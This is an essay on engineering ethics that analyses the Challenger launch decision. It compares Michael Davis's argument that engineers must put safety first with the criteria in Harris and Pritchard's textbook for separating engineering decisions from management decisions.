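# Engineering judgment and management judgment in safety-critical decisions

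## Michael Davis's argument that engineers must put safety first

Engineering judgment is a conclusion that someone reaches with engineering knowledge and by the engineering profession's standards, above all those on safety. Management judgment weighs everything that bears on an organization's interests, such as cost, schedule, customers and safety. Writers on engineering ethics have drawn the line between them largely from the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed.

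Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, based a general argument about engineers on a single request that a manager made the night before the launch. Most of its steps already appear in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), a teaching module first drafted in the August after the accident. Davis's essay *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) argues that a code of ethics is central to advising engineers, judging their conduct and understanding engineering as a profession. He later expanded the essay into a chapter of a book with the same main title (1998).

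Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening before the launch, its engineers and managers discussed the cold weather forecast with NASA on a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching because he feared that cold would weaken the O-rings, the rubber seals between the boosters' segments. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's staff in Utah left the line to talk privately. During this caucus, Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Davis asks exactly what Mason was requesting.

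Davis thinks Mason wanted Lund to keep his engineering knowledge in mind but act on it differently. He finds it implausible that Mason was only distinguishing managers, who handle people, from engineers, who handle things, because Mason was an engineer too and had just gone through the O-ring evidence himself. Under that distinction, Lund would have attended to his boss, his customer and his staff, and used his engineering knowledge only to follow what his engineers told him, as he might use a foreign language. For Davis, thinking like an engineer is a way of moving from knowledge to action, and American engineers have been writing down their standards for doing this in codes of ethics since 1912.

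### Why conscience and good management might have allowed the launch

Davis judges Lund only by what Lund could have known that evening, which makes the case against him less obvious than it seems in hindsight. Ordinary morality lets people weigh safety against other things. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that a parent who drives a child to school instead of using the bus slightly raises the chance that someone dies in traffic, yet nobody thinks the parent has done wrong. People may also give extra weight to the interests of those close to them, and Lund's and Mason's jobs were at risk. The evidence of danger was ominous but sketchy, because the engineers had done almost no testing below 40°F and had to extrapolate. An honest man could have consulted his conscience and decided the risk was worth running.

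Good management might have led to the same decision. The shuttle contract had earned Thiokol $150 million in profits, and the customer, NASA, wanted to launch. Luegenbiehl and Davis write out the speech that Mason could have made if Lund had refused him. In it, Mason says that the firm did hire an engineer, but one with common sense, and that Thiokol's future is at stake. He says that safety counts for a lot but other things count too, and that if the firm blocks this launch, NASA will start looking for a more agreeable supplier. The speech is neither stupid nor especially callous, and Davis treats it as the challenge his argument has to meet. He needs a reason, one that Lund would have to accept as a rational person, for refusing to weigh safety against other things.

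### The code as a convention among engineers

Davis bases his argument on a definition of a profession as a group of people who want to serve the same ideal and can serve it better by cooperating. For engineers, the ideal is roughly the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful physical systems. A code of ethics sets the terms of the cooperation, much as baseball players know from the rules what the others expect them to do with the ball. Davis calls the code a contract between professionals, though "convention" is the better word because nobody signs anything.

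He defends this account against two more familiar ones. Some people hold that engineers adopted codes because the respected professions, law and medicine, had them. The timing fits, since the American Bar Association adopted its first code in 1908 and the American Institute of Electrical Engineers followed in 1912. But imitation gives engineers no reason to care what their code contains, and some of the early American societies copied British civil engineers rather than American lawyers. Others see a code as something an occupation gives society in exchange for income, prestige and trust. Davis objects that society does not much care which code engineers adopt, and that the early codes devoted much of their space to how engineers should treat one another, which interested outsiders little. Both facts are easier to understand if engineers wrote the codes mainly for each other.

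Davis uses a thought experiment to show what engineers gain from a shared rule that public safety comes first. Without the rule, most working days would look the same, but an employer would occasionally ask an engineer for something profitable that put other people at risk, perhaps people she cared about. She could object only as a private person. The employer could then find another engineer without her scruples, and might rightly regard those scruples as a disability, like a tendency to make errors. Under that pressure, she and other engineers in her position would probably keep their opinions to themselves, and they would end up doing work that none of them wanted anyone to do.

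If engineers share a rule, and nearly every competent engineer would refuse the job on the same ground, an employer gains nothing by replacing the one who objects, and her refusal no longer looks like a personal quirk. She then has less to lose by doing the right thing. She also benefits from the rule as an ordinary person, since she lives among things that other engineers designed. Without such a rule, engineers face what economists call a collective action problem, in which people who each follow their own interest case by case all do worse than they would under a rule that everyone kept.

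Davis argues that engineers have reason to support a safety-first rule because of what that rule does for them. He rejects two arguments that would bind Lund to any code, whatever it said. The first is that Lund promised to follow the code, but he may never have joined an engineering society or promised anything. The second is that society demands obedience to the code, but no law requires it of all engineers, and law and public opinion have at times supported slavery. Davis adds that a game could award points for cutting off one's own fingers, and its rules would give nobody a reason to play. Engineering codes have not always put safety first. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's "first professional obligation", and the paramountcy clause, which requires engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount, came later.

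The remaining premise concerns fairness. By presenting himself as an engineer, Lund benefited from a practice that other engineers had built and maintained. That practice lets an engineer say no with some hope that the employer will defer, and that colleagues will help if the employer does not. To justify approving the launch, Lund would have to appeal to his own interest or Thiokol's. He could not allow such reasons in a code, or accept them from other engineers, without defeating the code's purpose. Davis compares the obligation to what lawyers call a contract implied in law, a duty based on what it is fair to ask of someone who has benefited from his own act.

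Luegenbiehl and Davis admit that this argument depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires. If they did not, the code would have no force and Lund would have only his private judgment to go on. As evidence that engineers do follow the code, Luegenbiehl and Davis cite the unanimous recommendation of Lund's own engineers against launching. This evidence seems thin, because it comes from one meeting at one firm, and two other engineers in the same case, Mason and Lund, supported launching within hours.

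### What Lund owed that night

If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, Lund's engineers had a right to expect his support. Davis argues that Lund should have replied that if Mason wanted a vice-president who would think like a manager, "you should not have hired an engineer."

Loyalty is only part of the answer, because the decision already had managers in it and Lund's post existed to provide an engineer's judgment. Mason had concluded that the rings should hold, and Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for shuttle programs, was ready to sign, but only if Lund approved. According to Davis, NASA had a good safety record because it did not launch unless the technical people agreed. Kilminster and NASA were both waiting for an engineer's judgment. Lund reasoned as a manager instead, but everyone who relied on his approval still took it for an engineer's. This was more dangerous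 than leaving his post vacant, since somebody would have noticed a vacancy.

The usual rules for conflicts with an employer fit this case badly. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) specifies whom engineers should notify when someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. But no one overruled Lund, who himself overruled the engineers he was supposed to represent.

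### Weighing safety and requiring it first

Davis argues that managers and engineers follow different rules for handling risk. A manager weighs safety against cost, schedule and the customer's wishes, and may give it a great deal of weight. An engineer requires a minimum of safety before those other goods count at all. Davis continued to treat the two occupations as an uneasy pair in "Engineering and Business Management: The Odd Couple", a reworked 2019 essay that appears as chapter 6 of *Engineering as a Global Profession* (Davis, 2021).

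An invented example shows where the two rules differ. A firm would gain 300, in any unit of money, by launching now and 100 by waiting for warmer weather. It puts the cost of losing the vehicle and crew at 10,000, and waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss. Under the weighing rule, the firm subtracts the expected loss from each option's gain and picks the option with the higher result. Under the minimum-first rule, it first discards any option with a risk of loss above 1 in 1,000, then makes the same comparison.

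| Risk of launching now | Result of launching now | Result of waiting | Weighing rule | Minimum-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 − 100 = 200 | 100 − 1 = 99 | Launch | Wait |
| 1 in 5,000 | 300 − 2 = 298 | 100 − 1 = 99 | Launch | Launch |

The rules lead to different decisions when the risk is 1 in 100, but to the same decision when it is 1 in 5,000. They match in the second case because the engineer's rule does not require the safest option available. Once both options meet its safety standard, money and schedule count in full.

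Even careful managers can be led to launch by weighing risks against benefits. Suppose they count a lost crew as a loss of 50,000. At a risk of 1 in 100 they would now wait, because launching yields 300 − 500 = −200 and waiting yields 100 − 5 = 95. But if the gain from launching rises to 600, launching yields 100 and they launch again. Whatever finite loss they assign to the crew, a large enough gain will outweigh it, whereas no gain would change the engineer's decision. An impatient customer can therefore sway a weigher by making refusal more damaging. A weigher can also fill in missing data with a best guess and carry on, whereas Lund's engineers, with almost no tests below 40°F, could not show that the seals met any minimum.

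### Microscopic vision

The convention argument explains what was wrong with Lund's decision, but not how he could reverse himself without any new test results after opposing the launch that same day. Davis took up that question in his 1989 essay "Explaining Wrongdoing", which became chapter 5 of *Thinking Like an Engineer*. He calls what happened "microscopic vision". In a review of the book, the philosopher Edmund Byrne (2000) summarizes this as heightened information about a small domain without a compensating awareness of what lies beyond.

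The comparison with a microscope is apt because the instrument reveals detail within a small circle but hides everything outside it, and training for a role has a similar effect. A good manager notices things about a contract, a customer's mood or a team's morale that most engineers would miss, and the skill is worth having. On this reading, Mason asked Lund to switch from an engineer's view to a manager's. Lund could do so and still care about the astronauts, but he would give more weight to the contract and the customer and less to the behavior of cold rubber.

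According to Byrne, Davis accepts that the narrowing can be conventional or deliberate. Price fixers no longer consider what they do improper, while insider traders typically know they are doing wrong and hope nobody catches them. Lund seems closer to the price fixer, though his view narrowed in one evening, at somebody's request. Davis recommends that employers use codes, audits and seminars, which widen the view again by making employees notice the ethical side of their work.

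A career can gradually lead an engineer to think like a manager, as Mason's request did quickly. The National Academies' *Engineering in an Increasingly Complex Society* cites an old survey in which roughly two thirds of engineers who had graduated between 1884 and 1924 became managers within 15 years of leaving college. It also describes Alfred Sloan, an engineer who became president of General Motors. Sloan knew that safety glass would make cars safer. He said he regretted that the company had to consider its profit position before, perhaps, the safety of its customers, "but it cannot be otherwise." The report comments that Sloan accepted the market as a fact of nature, as absolute as the physical facts that engineers learn as students. That description fits someone who has held one perspective for so long that he no longer notices it.

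An explanation of this kind can become an excuse, and Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, observes that "the organization" serves engineers quite well as a way to avoid responsibility. Engineering training also narrows the view. An engineer absorbed in seals may miss how a delay affects everyone else. The fact that Lund saw only part of the picture therefore cannot by itself show that he was looking at the wrong part, and Davis still needs the convention to show that.

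### Engineers who never agreed

Most American engineers hold no license that a state board could take away. An engineer need not belong to a professional society, and the societies rarely expel or even censure members who break their codes. In an encyclopedia article on engineering ethics, Davis reports that the profession never accepts the plea "I didn't promise to follow the code", because the engineer took on that commitment by claiming to be an engineer.

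The profession's constant refusal to accept the plea does not show that the refusal is right. A standard objection to arguments from fairness is that giving people benefits they did not ask for does not oblige them to give anything in return. Davis has a decent reply in Lund's case, because Lund sought the benefits by taking a post with "engineering" in its title and the authority that came with it. The reply is weaker for people who are less clearly engineers. For doubtful cases, Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that a question belongs to engineering ethics if the person is using engineering knowledge, or a power that he holds partly because he is an engineer. Lund easily meets this test, but Sloan's case is arguable because nobody at General Motors was waiting for his approval as an engineer.

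A related difficulty is who counts as an engineer. Byrne notes that Davis does not count software engineers, in part because their own code deviates too much from the engineers' codes. If so, an occupation can stand outside the convention by writing a different one, even when lives depend on its members' work.

Byrne mainly objects that Davis makes codes essential to a profession and then gives equal attention to how little effect they have. Byrne points out that the engineers Davis interviewed at companies stressed safety and quality but were not conscious of codes. This finding is less of a problem for Davis than Byrne suggests, because Davis requires only that engineers generally act as the code directs, whether or not they know it exists. But the written code then matters rather little, because Lund is bound by the conduct that engineers expect of one another, and the text is at best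 a good record of that conduct.

### How safe is safe enough

Calling safety "paramount" places it above other goods but does not set a required level of safety. Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine Lund reading the main engineering codes and find that they offer him less help than one might hope. The NSPE code partly defined safety as conformity to "accepted standards", but this use of O-rings was so new that no manual of safety specifications covered it.

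Engineers must protect the public, but it is hard to say whether that includes the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's customer and were not bystanders. If "the public" means everyone at once, hardly any danger counts, since few dangers fall on everyone roughly equally. If it means anyone at all, engineers could not build airplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants, all of which put somebody at some risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis define the public as those whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time for deliberation leaves them vulnerable to what engineers do. A person can then belong to the public with respect to one danger and not another. The astronauts belonged to it with respect to the O-rings, because they did not know about that danger, but not with respect to the ice on the boosters, because they had full information about the ice and could have aborted the launch over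 it.

This gives Lund an option that is easy to miss in the story of the two hats. He could have refused approval, or he could have insisted that someone brief the crew and let them decide. Briefing the crew would have replaced a number that nobody had with the consent of the people at risk, which improves on merely calling safety "paramount". Seeking consent suits seven astronauts much better than the neighbors of a chemical plant, who cannot all be gathered in a room and will not all give the same answer.

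It is also unclear how strictly safety comes first. Elsewhere in the module, Luegenbiehl and Davis discuss an officer of an engineering society who learns that its president bribes officials. In deciding how to protect the public, they write, she may consider other interests, if at all, only when choosing between options that protect the public equally well and better than any alternative. This is far stricter than requiring a minimum level of safety. In the launch example, it would require waiting even if launching now carried a risk of only 1 in 5,000, because waiting would lower the risk to 1 in 10,000. An engineer who followed such a rule everywhere could hardly ever finish a design, and they also insist that no rational engineer would endorse a code that made engineering virtually impossible. The minimum-first reading therefore seems better, but it requires someone to set the minimum.

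The society's own ethics board also leaves room for judgment. NSPE's *Code Enforcement*, a ruling on one engineer's dilemma, describes the duty to the public as among the most basic that engineers have, and adds that an engineer may sometimes have to balance competing obligations to protect public health and safety. Engineers can do this by weighing one safety protection against another, without considering profit. Even so, engineers who all hold safety paramount can disagree about what to do.

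The gap matters less in Lund's case because his engineers had already judged unanimously that this launch was not safe enough, and he had agreed with them. He changed his answer because he began to treat the risk differently, and the paramountcy clause does address how to treat risk. The clause would have helped him much less if his engineers had been evenly divided.

### A role that asks for more than ordinary morality

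If ordinary morality lets a parent weigh a small risk to strangers, but the code forbids Lund to weigh a risk to seven astronauts against his firm's interests, then engineers are held to a stricter standard than ordinary morality. Davis accepts this. By "engineering ethics" he means, among other things, special standards that apply to members of a group just because they are members. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, an online textbook chapter that opens with Davis's account of the eve of the launch, agrees and compares the engineer with a doctor. Patients expect a doctor to choose the treatment best for their health, regardless of the effect on her schedule or the hospital's income.

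The textbook chapter instead bases the duty on trust, because people who cannot tell for themselves whether a bridge will hold have to trust those who can. Davis bases it chiefly on what engineers owe one another. This is awkward because it implies that Lund let down the engineers who built the practice, while most people would say he wronged the astronauts. Davis could reply that the astronauts also had a claim on Lund under ordinary morality, but that he might have weighed it against other claims if the convention had not made it decisive. This reply seems right but incomplete. It is easier to accept if one adds the textbook's point about trust, which is compatible with the convention argument.

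Byrne raises the opposite objection. He worries that Davis's approach asks too little of engineers because it limits their duties to what a professional organization demands. He cites Davis's view that engineers do not deserve blame for disregarding the social consequences of labor-saving devices, about which they "can only guess", because those consequences are society's responsibility. An engineer who thinks this way might believe she has met all her obligations once she has done everything the code lists.

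The early module is more guarded than the position Byrne criticizes. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that people have responsibilities beyond their profession and cannot escape blame merely by showing that their profession told them to act as they did. They advise that any interpretation of the code that seems to require something morally wrong is almost certainly mistaken. On this reading, a profession may add to what morality requires of its members but may not subtract from it. The added requirements delay employers' launches and put their contracts at risk. Employers are free to avoid this by not asking engineers for their approval, but Thiokol had asked for it.

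## Criteria for telling an engineering decision from a management decision

Davis explains how an engineer should respond when asked for her approval, but not which decisions should require it. A company that sent every decision to its engineers would soon be unable to operate, but if it sent them none, it could endanger people without any engineer breaking the code. In the textbook *Engineering Ethics* (6th ed., 2019), Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and their co-authors propose criteria for telling engineering decisions from management decisions.

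### Two definitions with different conditions

Harris, Pritchard and their co-authors start from the roles of engineers and managers. Engineers use technical knowledge to make things useful to the organization and its customers, but they also answer to a profession outside it. Managers look after the organization's well-being, which they measure mostly in money, but also in public image and morale. The textbook follows Davis in saying that managers weigh everything together, while engineers tend to use the minimum-first rule.

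A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that engineering standards should at least govern. A decision qualifies if it involves technical matters that need engineering expertise, or if it falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect the public's health and safety.

A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should at least govern. It must concern the well-being of the organization, including cost, scheduling, marketing and employee morale, and it must not force engineers or other professionals into unacceptable compromises of their own technical or ethical standards.

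The definitions are deliberately asymmetrical. Managers may make a decision only if it does not unacceptably compromise anyone's professional standards, but an engineering decision stays with engineers even if their answer is expensive or late. If the only safe valve is expensive, the choice of valve is still an engineering decision. The textbook's rule is that management standards should not override engineering standards when the two substantially conflict, especially over safety and perhaps even over quality.

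Under both definitions, who makes a decision can be separate from which standards govern it, so a manager may make a proper engineering decision provided that she uses engineering standards. This matters in a firm like Thiokol, where Lund and Mason were each both an engineer and a manager, and a rule based on job titles would not have shown which standards applied to their decisions. Engineers should also advise on management decisions, since they are often the first to see that a product will be hard to repair or that a better design exists.

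The condition on managers protects other professionals as well as engineers. A manager who orders an accountant to hide a loss is not making a proper management decision, but the order is hardly a proper engineering decision either, because it involves no engineering. Harris and his co-authors avoid this gap by assuming, for the sake of the analysis, that every decision belongs either to engineers or to managers. The assumption is harmless when the question is which of two colleagues should choose a valve, but less so when the people in danger belong to neither group, because it rules out that they, or a regulator acting for them, should decide.

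### Comparing a disputed case with clear ones

Harris and his co-authors describe the definitions as features that engineering and management decisions ordinarily have, not as a way to sort every case. They deliberately leave terms such as "technical matters", "safety" and "unacceptable" undefined. In their view, some cases are clear without a definition, and no definition would resolve all the others. They use a method called line-drawing for the unclear cases.

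The method compares a disputed case with two clear cases, one at each end. One lists the features that make each clear case clear, then marks which end the disputed case is nearer to on each feature. The textbook introduces the method with bribery. A vendor plainly bribes an engineer if it gives her $10,000 before she chooses a supplier and its product is the worst and most expensive on the market. A two-dollar pen that arrives after she has chosen the best and cheapest product is plainly not a bribe. In the disputed case, an engineer named Victor recommends a company's steel studs and the next day receives a free trip to its technical forum in Jamaica. The size of the gift resembles a bribe but the timing does not, and the textbook's answer is that the trip is probably not a bribe, though it is close enough to one to cause concern.

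Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, describes the method as a version of casuistry, an old technique of reasoning from agreed cases. A commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to protect people in medical research rediscovered casuistry by accident. Its members had deep religious and philosophical differences and made little progress until they discussed particular experiments and found they could agree on what made the bad ones bad. Harris warns that the method is conservative, because it takes people's present judgments about the clear cases as correct, and that it may fail in new cases that have no clear examples to compare with. It also needs a profession whose members agree on the clear cases, and he thought engineers had discussed theirs less than doctors had.

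He adds that some features matter more than others, so whoever uses line-drawing has to decide how much weight to give each mark as well as where to put it. He stresses that such methods "are not algorithms".

### Three versions of a choice of valve

The textbook applies line-drawing to the case of Jane Johnson, an engineer helping to design a chemical plant that her firm will build for itself. She has to choose between valve A and valve B, and the facts change from one version of the case to the next.

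| | Unsafe valve or safe valve | Equally safe valves | Slightly safer valve or cheaper, faster valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and quality | B fails the minimum specifications and has caused several fatal disasters; A is state of the art | A and B are equal | A has a slightly better record of long-term reliability |
| Cost | A costs 5 percent more, which the firm can easily afford | B is 15 percent cheaper | B is 10 percent cheaper |
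| Delivery | No difference mentioned | B arrives much sooner | B arrives sooner |
| Business interests | A friend of Jane's manager sells B | B's maker may become a customer; A's maker may become a bigger one, but would take longer and cost more to win | B has a marketing advantage |
| Who should decide | Engineers | Managers | Reasonable people may disagree |

The choice between an unsafe valve and a safe one is clearly an engineering decision, but a manager who cared only about money would probably make the same choice. Suppose the unsafe valve costs $10,000, the safe one costs $10,500, and a fatal accident would cost the firm $10 million. Saving $500 is not worth it if the unsafe valve raises the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 20,000, and a valve with its record surely does. The example is a clear case of an engineering decision, but it doesn't test the distinction, because weighing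 costs and requiring minimum safety lead to the same valve. The distinction matters when an option fails the engineers' minimum but still looks profitable after a manager has counted the danger, as might happen with a launch that has a 1 in 100 risk of disaster and a very impatient customer.

Before a manager can choose between two equally safe valves on business grounds, an engineer has to establish that they are equally safe. Read literally, the technical ground for an engineering decision therefore covers almost any purchase of industrial equipment, which would leave managers very little to decide. It seems better to say that the engineers' part ends once they report that both valves are good enough, and that the remaining choice between suppliers needs no engineering.

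For the version with the slightly safer valve, Harris and his co-authors ask whether ordering B would be an unacceptable compromise, and whether the savings are large enough to outweigh the difference in reliability. They conclude that people of good will might differ, and that one cannot just count the features on each side. The result depends on how much weight safety gets, since only safety favors the engineers, while cost, delivery and marketing favor the managers. If safety weighs twice as much as each of the others, the managers win by three to two, but if it weighs four times as much, the engineers win by four to three. The method doesn't supply the weight, and Jane and her manager would very likely choose different ones, so their argument about the valve would become an argument about who should choose the weight.

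The procedure is also odd because listing all the features of a case and balancing them is how the textbook says managers think. An engineer using the minimum-first rule would ask whether valve B meets the specifications for the job. The savings matter only if it does, in which case the engineers' standards are satisfied and the firm may buy the cheaper valve. The third version is hard mainly because it doesn't say whether valve B meets the specifications. A reader who knew this could often classify the case without weighing anything, although the specifications themselves might still be open to dispute.

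Harris had earlier used almost the same choice, between a product and a slightly safer but considerably more expensive one, to illustrate a moral conflict facing a single engineer. The engineer has one obligation to make products safe and another to make them inexpensive. The textbook also includes economy of design among the standards of good engineering. Cost is therefore partly an engineer's concern, and a decision does not become a management decision just because it involves money.

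### Mason's two reasons

Mason defended the launch recommendation on 25 February 1986 before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers. Harris and his co-authors find two reasons in his testimony for treating the launch as a management decision: the engineers were not unanimous, and nobody could calculate how long the cold O-ring would take to move into its sealing position. Mason gave these reasons in answer to different questions. He used the disagreement to explain why he had polled only managers at the end of Thiokol's private caucus, and the missing calculation to explain his remark about the hats. Both reasons can support the argument that if no engineering standard clearly ruled out the launch, recommending it forced no engineer into an unacceptable compromise.

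The evidence that the engineers were divided is weak. Mason testified that everyone, including the engineers, had agreed with the original recommendation not to launch. Rogers asked whether any engineers had later said they had changed their minds, and Mason answered, "Not per se, no." He thought that two engineers, Macbeth and Kapp, supported the launch, but he had judged this from the discussion and from knowing the men, and had not asked them to vote. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, recalls in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that Mason quietly asked whether he was the only one in favor of launching. Harris and his co-authors take this to suggest that Mason knew of no engineer who supported the launch at that point. They accept that the engineers may still have disagreed somewhat, which would have made the engineering case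 less compelling.

Mason's conclusion that managers should decide would not follow even if the engineers had been evenly divided. Whether a cold seal will close in time is still a technical question when experts disagree about it, and lives still depend on the answer, so both grounds for an engineering decision remain. A rule that managers may take over whenever engineers disagree would also be easy to exploit, since a manager would need to find only one engineer who shared his opinion. But a rule that any single objection stops a launch would stop far too many launches. Engineers therefore need a way to settle disagreements among themselves by their own standards. Mason's poll did not do this, because he asked Lund, Kilminster and the head of the space division, and only Lund was there to speak for engineering.

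Another reason for calling the decision a management one is the lack of a calculation. Mason told the commission that, without data on the ring's movement, "it was going to take a judgment, rather than a precise engineering calculation". Harris and his co-authors reply that the failure of the seals could destroy the shuttle, so engineering considerations came first whether or not anyone could quantify them. They also concede that the engineers' judgment was less decisive than it might have been, because engineers like to have numbers and Boisjoly could argue only, from limited data, that the damage seemed to go with low temperature.

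By Mason's reasoning, engineers decide only what they can calculate, and managers decide everything else. This would be perverse, because managers would make the decisions that engineers knew least about, which include some of the most dangerous. Engineers have standards for such situations, such as moving beyond what has already worked only in small steps. The O-rings had been at 53°F for the coldest earlier launch and were forecast to be at 29°F for this one. Neil Armstrong, the commission's vice chairman, described to Mason how aircraft testers use the results of past flights to decide how much farther they are willing to go on the next. Another member, Arthur Walker, asked whether Thiokol had worked out a temperature below which a launch would be unsafe. Mason said that it had not, because it was dealing with one specific condition and was not looking for a threshold. An engineer can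 set a cautious limit without a precise calculation, as Lund did in his first recommendation.

Harris and his co-authors also find no evidence that refusing to launch would have threatened Thiokol's survival. They argue that the astronauts had not consented to the danger and that the burden of proof had shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that on this evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they could not do.

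The argument about survival is the weakest of these, because a management decision only has to concern the organization's well-being, and annoying NASA while a contract was up for renewal certainly did. Even if that argument fails, the launch would still have had to meet the condition about professional standards. The authors conclude that the launch was properly an engineering decision, though perhaps not a perfectly clear one, and that Lund should have kept his engineering hat on. That seems right, and the rule about small steps supports it best, because Lund could have applied it that evening without knowing how the flight would end.

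### Two meanings of the management hat

Mason's remark can mean two things. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare interpret it as saying that the engineering data shows a risk but managerial criteria also need considering. Davis understands it in roughly the same way. Mason's own explanation was that Lund had to use judgment because there was no calculation to rely on. If so, he was asking Lund to stop waiting for a number rather than to think about the contract.

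If Mason wanted Lund to weigh goods other than safety, he was asking Lund to accept his engineers' view of the danger and let something else outweigh it. The definition of a management decision rules out that compromise. If Mason only wanted a decision without a calculation, the contract played no part in the decision, and the managers were judging for themselves whether the seals would hold.

Mason's testimony fits his own interpretation. He told the commission that cost had no bearing on the decision, that the caucus did not discuss the effect on the schedule, and that "We simply addressed the issue of flight safety." He gave technical reasons. Thiokol had cut large pieces out of O-rings and found that they still sealed, which suggested that the main ring could survive about three times the erosion seen on the earlier cold flight. If the main ring moved too slowly and let gas past, the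 backup ring would already be in position to seal.

This defense does not help Mason's case, because it makes the launch recommendation more clearly an engineering decision than the less flattering interpretation does. If the organization's interests played no part, the recommendation did not meet even the first condition for a management decision. It was then a technical judgment about safety, which managers made after the engineers most worried about the seals had argued against launching.

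Mason had obvious reasons to deny that the customer influenced him, but he did not deny it entirely. He admitted to some pressure, which he considered normal, and to pride in Thiokol's record of supporting every launch so far. Rogers asked whether the remark had put pressure on a subordinate to change his mind, and Mason replied that he hoped not, "but it could be interpreted that way." The remark may well have carried both meanings. When the data are too thin to settle a question, people can more easily reach the answer a customer wants, and they may sincerely believe they have considered only safety.

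### What counts as an unacceptable compromise

These criteria depend mostly on the meaning of "unacceptable". If engineers decide what is unacceptable, they can take any decision away from managers by objecting to it, but if managers decide, the condition restrains nobody. The textbook's other phrase, "substantial conflict", has the same problem, and Harris and his co-authors admit that what counts as substantial may often be controversial.

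They do set one limit on engineers. If engineers want much more than acceptable safety or quality, it is not clear that their judgment should prevail. This concession rules out the strict reading of "paramount", on which engineers must insist on the safest option available. Jane could still recommend the more reliable valve, but she could not demand it as a matter of professional standards if the cheaper one comfortably met the requirements of the job. The concession is consistent with the minimum-first rule, and both depend on someone setting the minimum.

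Written specifications can sometimes supply an engineering standard for a decision, but people may still disagree about what they mean, as in the Challenger case. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's shuttle motor project, testified to the commission about a requirement that the motor work between 40°F and 90°F. The night before the launch, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, told him that 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was predicted to be 55°F, so other parts could be colder. McDonald found this absurd because there was so much propellant that it would hardly cool even after a fairly long time in severe cold. On Mulloy's reading, the seals could then have frozen without breaching the limit. McDonald learned only later that a specification for the whole shuttle went down to about 31°F, while the forecast for the launch time was 26°F. If the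 people on the call that night had applied that limit to the forecast, they would have had a written engineering standard against launching and much less need to discuss whose judgment should count.

The textbook's examples do not always treat uncertainty the same way. In one, a cleaner process might cost enough to put a company out of business, while the cheaper process pollutes more and nobody knows whether the pollution is a substantial threat to health. Harris and his co-authors say that reasonable people might disagree about whether engineering or management considerations should prevail. Yet they assign the Challenger decision to the engineers, even though that danger was also uncertain. One difference is that the launch could kill seven people at once, and there was evidence of a specific way this could happen. Another is that the company in the pollution example may not survive. Only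 the first difference fits the definitions, which make no exception for a company in financial trouble. Such an exception would let a company gain control over safety decisions by running short of money.

### Who decides which kind of decision it is

Someone also has to apply the criteria, and who has the power to do so can matter more than the criteria. On the afternoon before the launch, McDonald asked a colleague in Utah to involve Lund and the other engineers. He told the commission that he had wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision", and had asked for a recommended launch temperature with reasons to support it. McDonald was responsible for his project's cost and schedule as well as its technical performance, so he was a manager assigning the decision to engineers. When NASA asked Kilminster, also a manager, for his recommendation, he too deferred at first,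 saying that he could not go against the engineers.

During the caucus, Mason reclassified the engineering decision as a management decision. He stood three levels above McDonald, who was in Florida and not on the line. Nobody at Thiokol seems to have had the job of asking whether Mason was entitled to do this. Mason agreed when Rogers asked whether he had realized that he and his colleagues were in effect deciding to launch.

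Most real decisions mix technical and business questions, but the two can often be separated, and separating them would remove many of these disputes. Engineers can say which valves meet the standard, and managers can choose among those valves by price, delivery and customer. For the launch, Thiokol's engineers could have said at what temperatures the boosters were fit to fly, and managers could have decided whether to use any of the days that qualified. McDonald's request for a temperature would have divided the work this way. A yes-or-no recommendation for one particular morning combined the two questions and left Lund responsible for both.

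Some decisions are hard to classify. Under the definitions, managers may decide only where no professional has to make an unacceptable compromise, so someone must check for such a compromise before the managers take over. A senior manager who wants a particular answer is badly placed to do this. It would therefore be safer to treat a doubtful decision as an engineering decision until the engineers concerned agree that their standards are not at risk. Engineers could then keep control of decisions by calling every preference a standard. A manager who thinks they are overreaching could ask for neutral people from outside the organization, which *Engineering Ethics* recommends in its general advice on disputes at work when those inside are too involved to judge.

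## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The minimum-first rule and the criteria in *Engineering Ethics* both need a minimum level of safety but leave open who should set it. This is hard to settle partly because the phrase "safety decision" covers three questions: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much risk is acceptable.

The likelihood that a cold seal will fail is a technical question about rubber, gas pressure and past flights. The severity of a failure is only partly a technical question. Engineers could work out that a failed joint might destroy the shuttle, and from December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could cause the loss of the vehicle or crew. But engineers cannot calculate how many weeks of delay a life is worth. Whether a risk is acceptable is even less of a technical question. Two engineers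 can agree that a launch has a 1 in 100 chance of killing seven people and still disagree about whether to go ahead, without either having made a technical mistake.

Engineers can still help judge whether a risk is acceptable. The paramountcy clause ranks safety above other goods, and engineers who apply a written specification are often relying on an earlier decision about how much risk to tolerate, one that others have already accepted. No such specification covered the O-rings, so somebody had to make that decision afresh.

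At NASA, a project manager decided how much risk was acceptable. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that after a primary seal failed on a 1985 flight, Mulloy, the booster manager, placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, so they could hardly have decided that the risk was acceptable.

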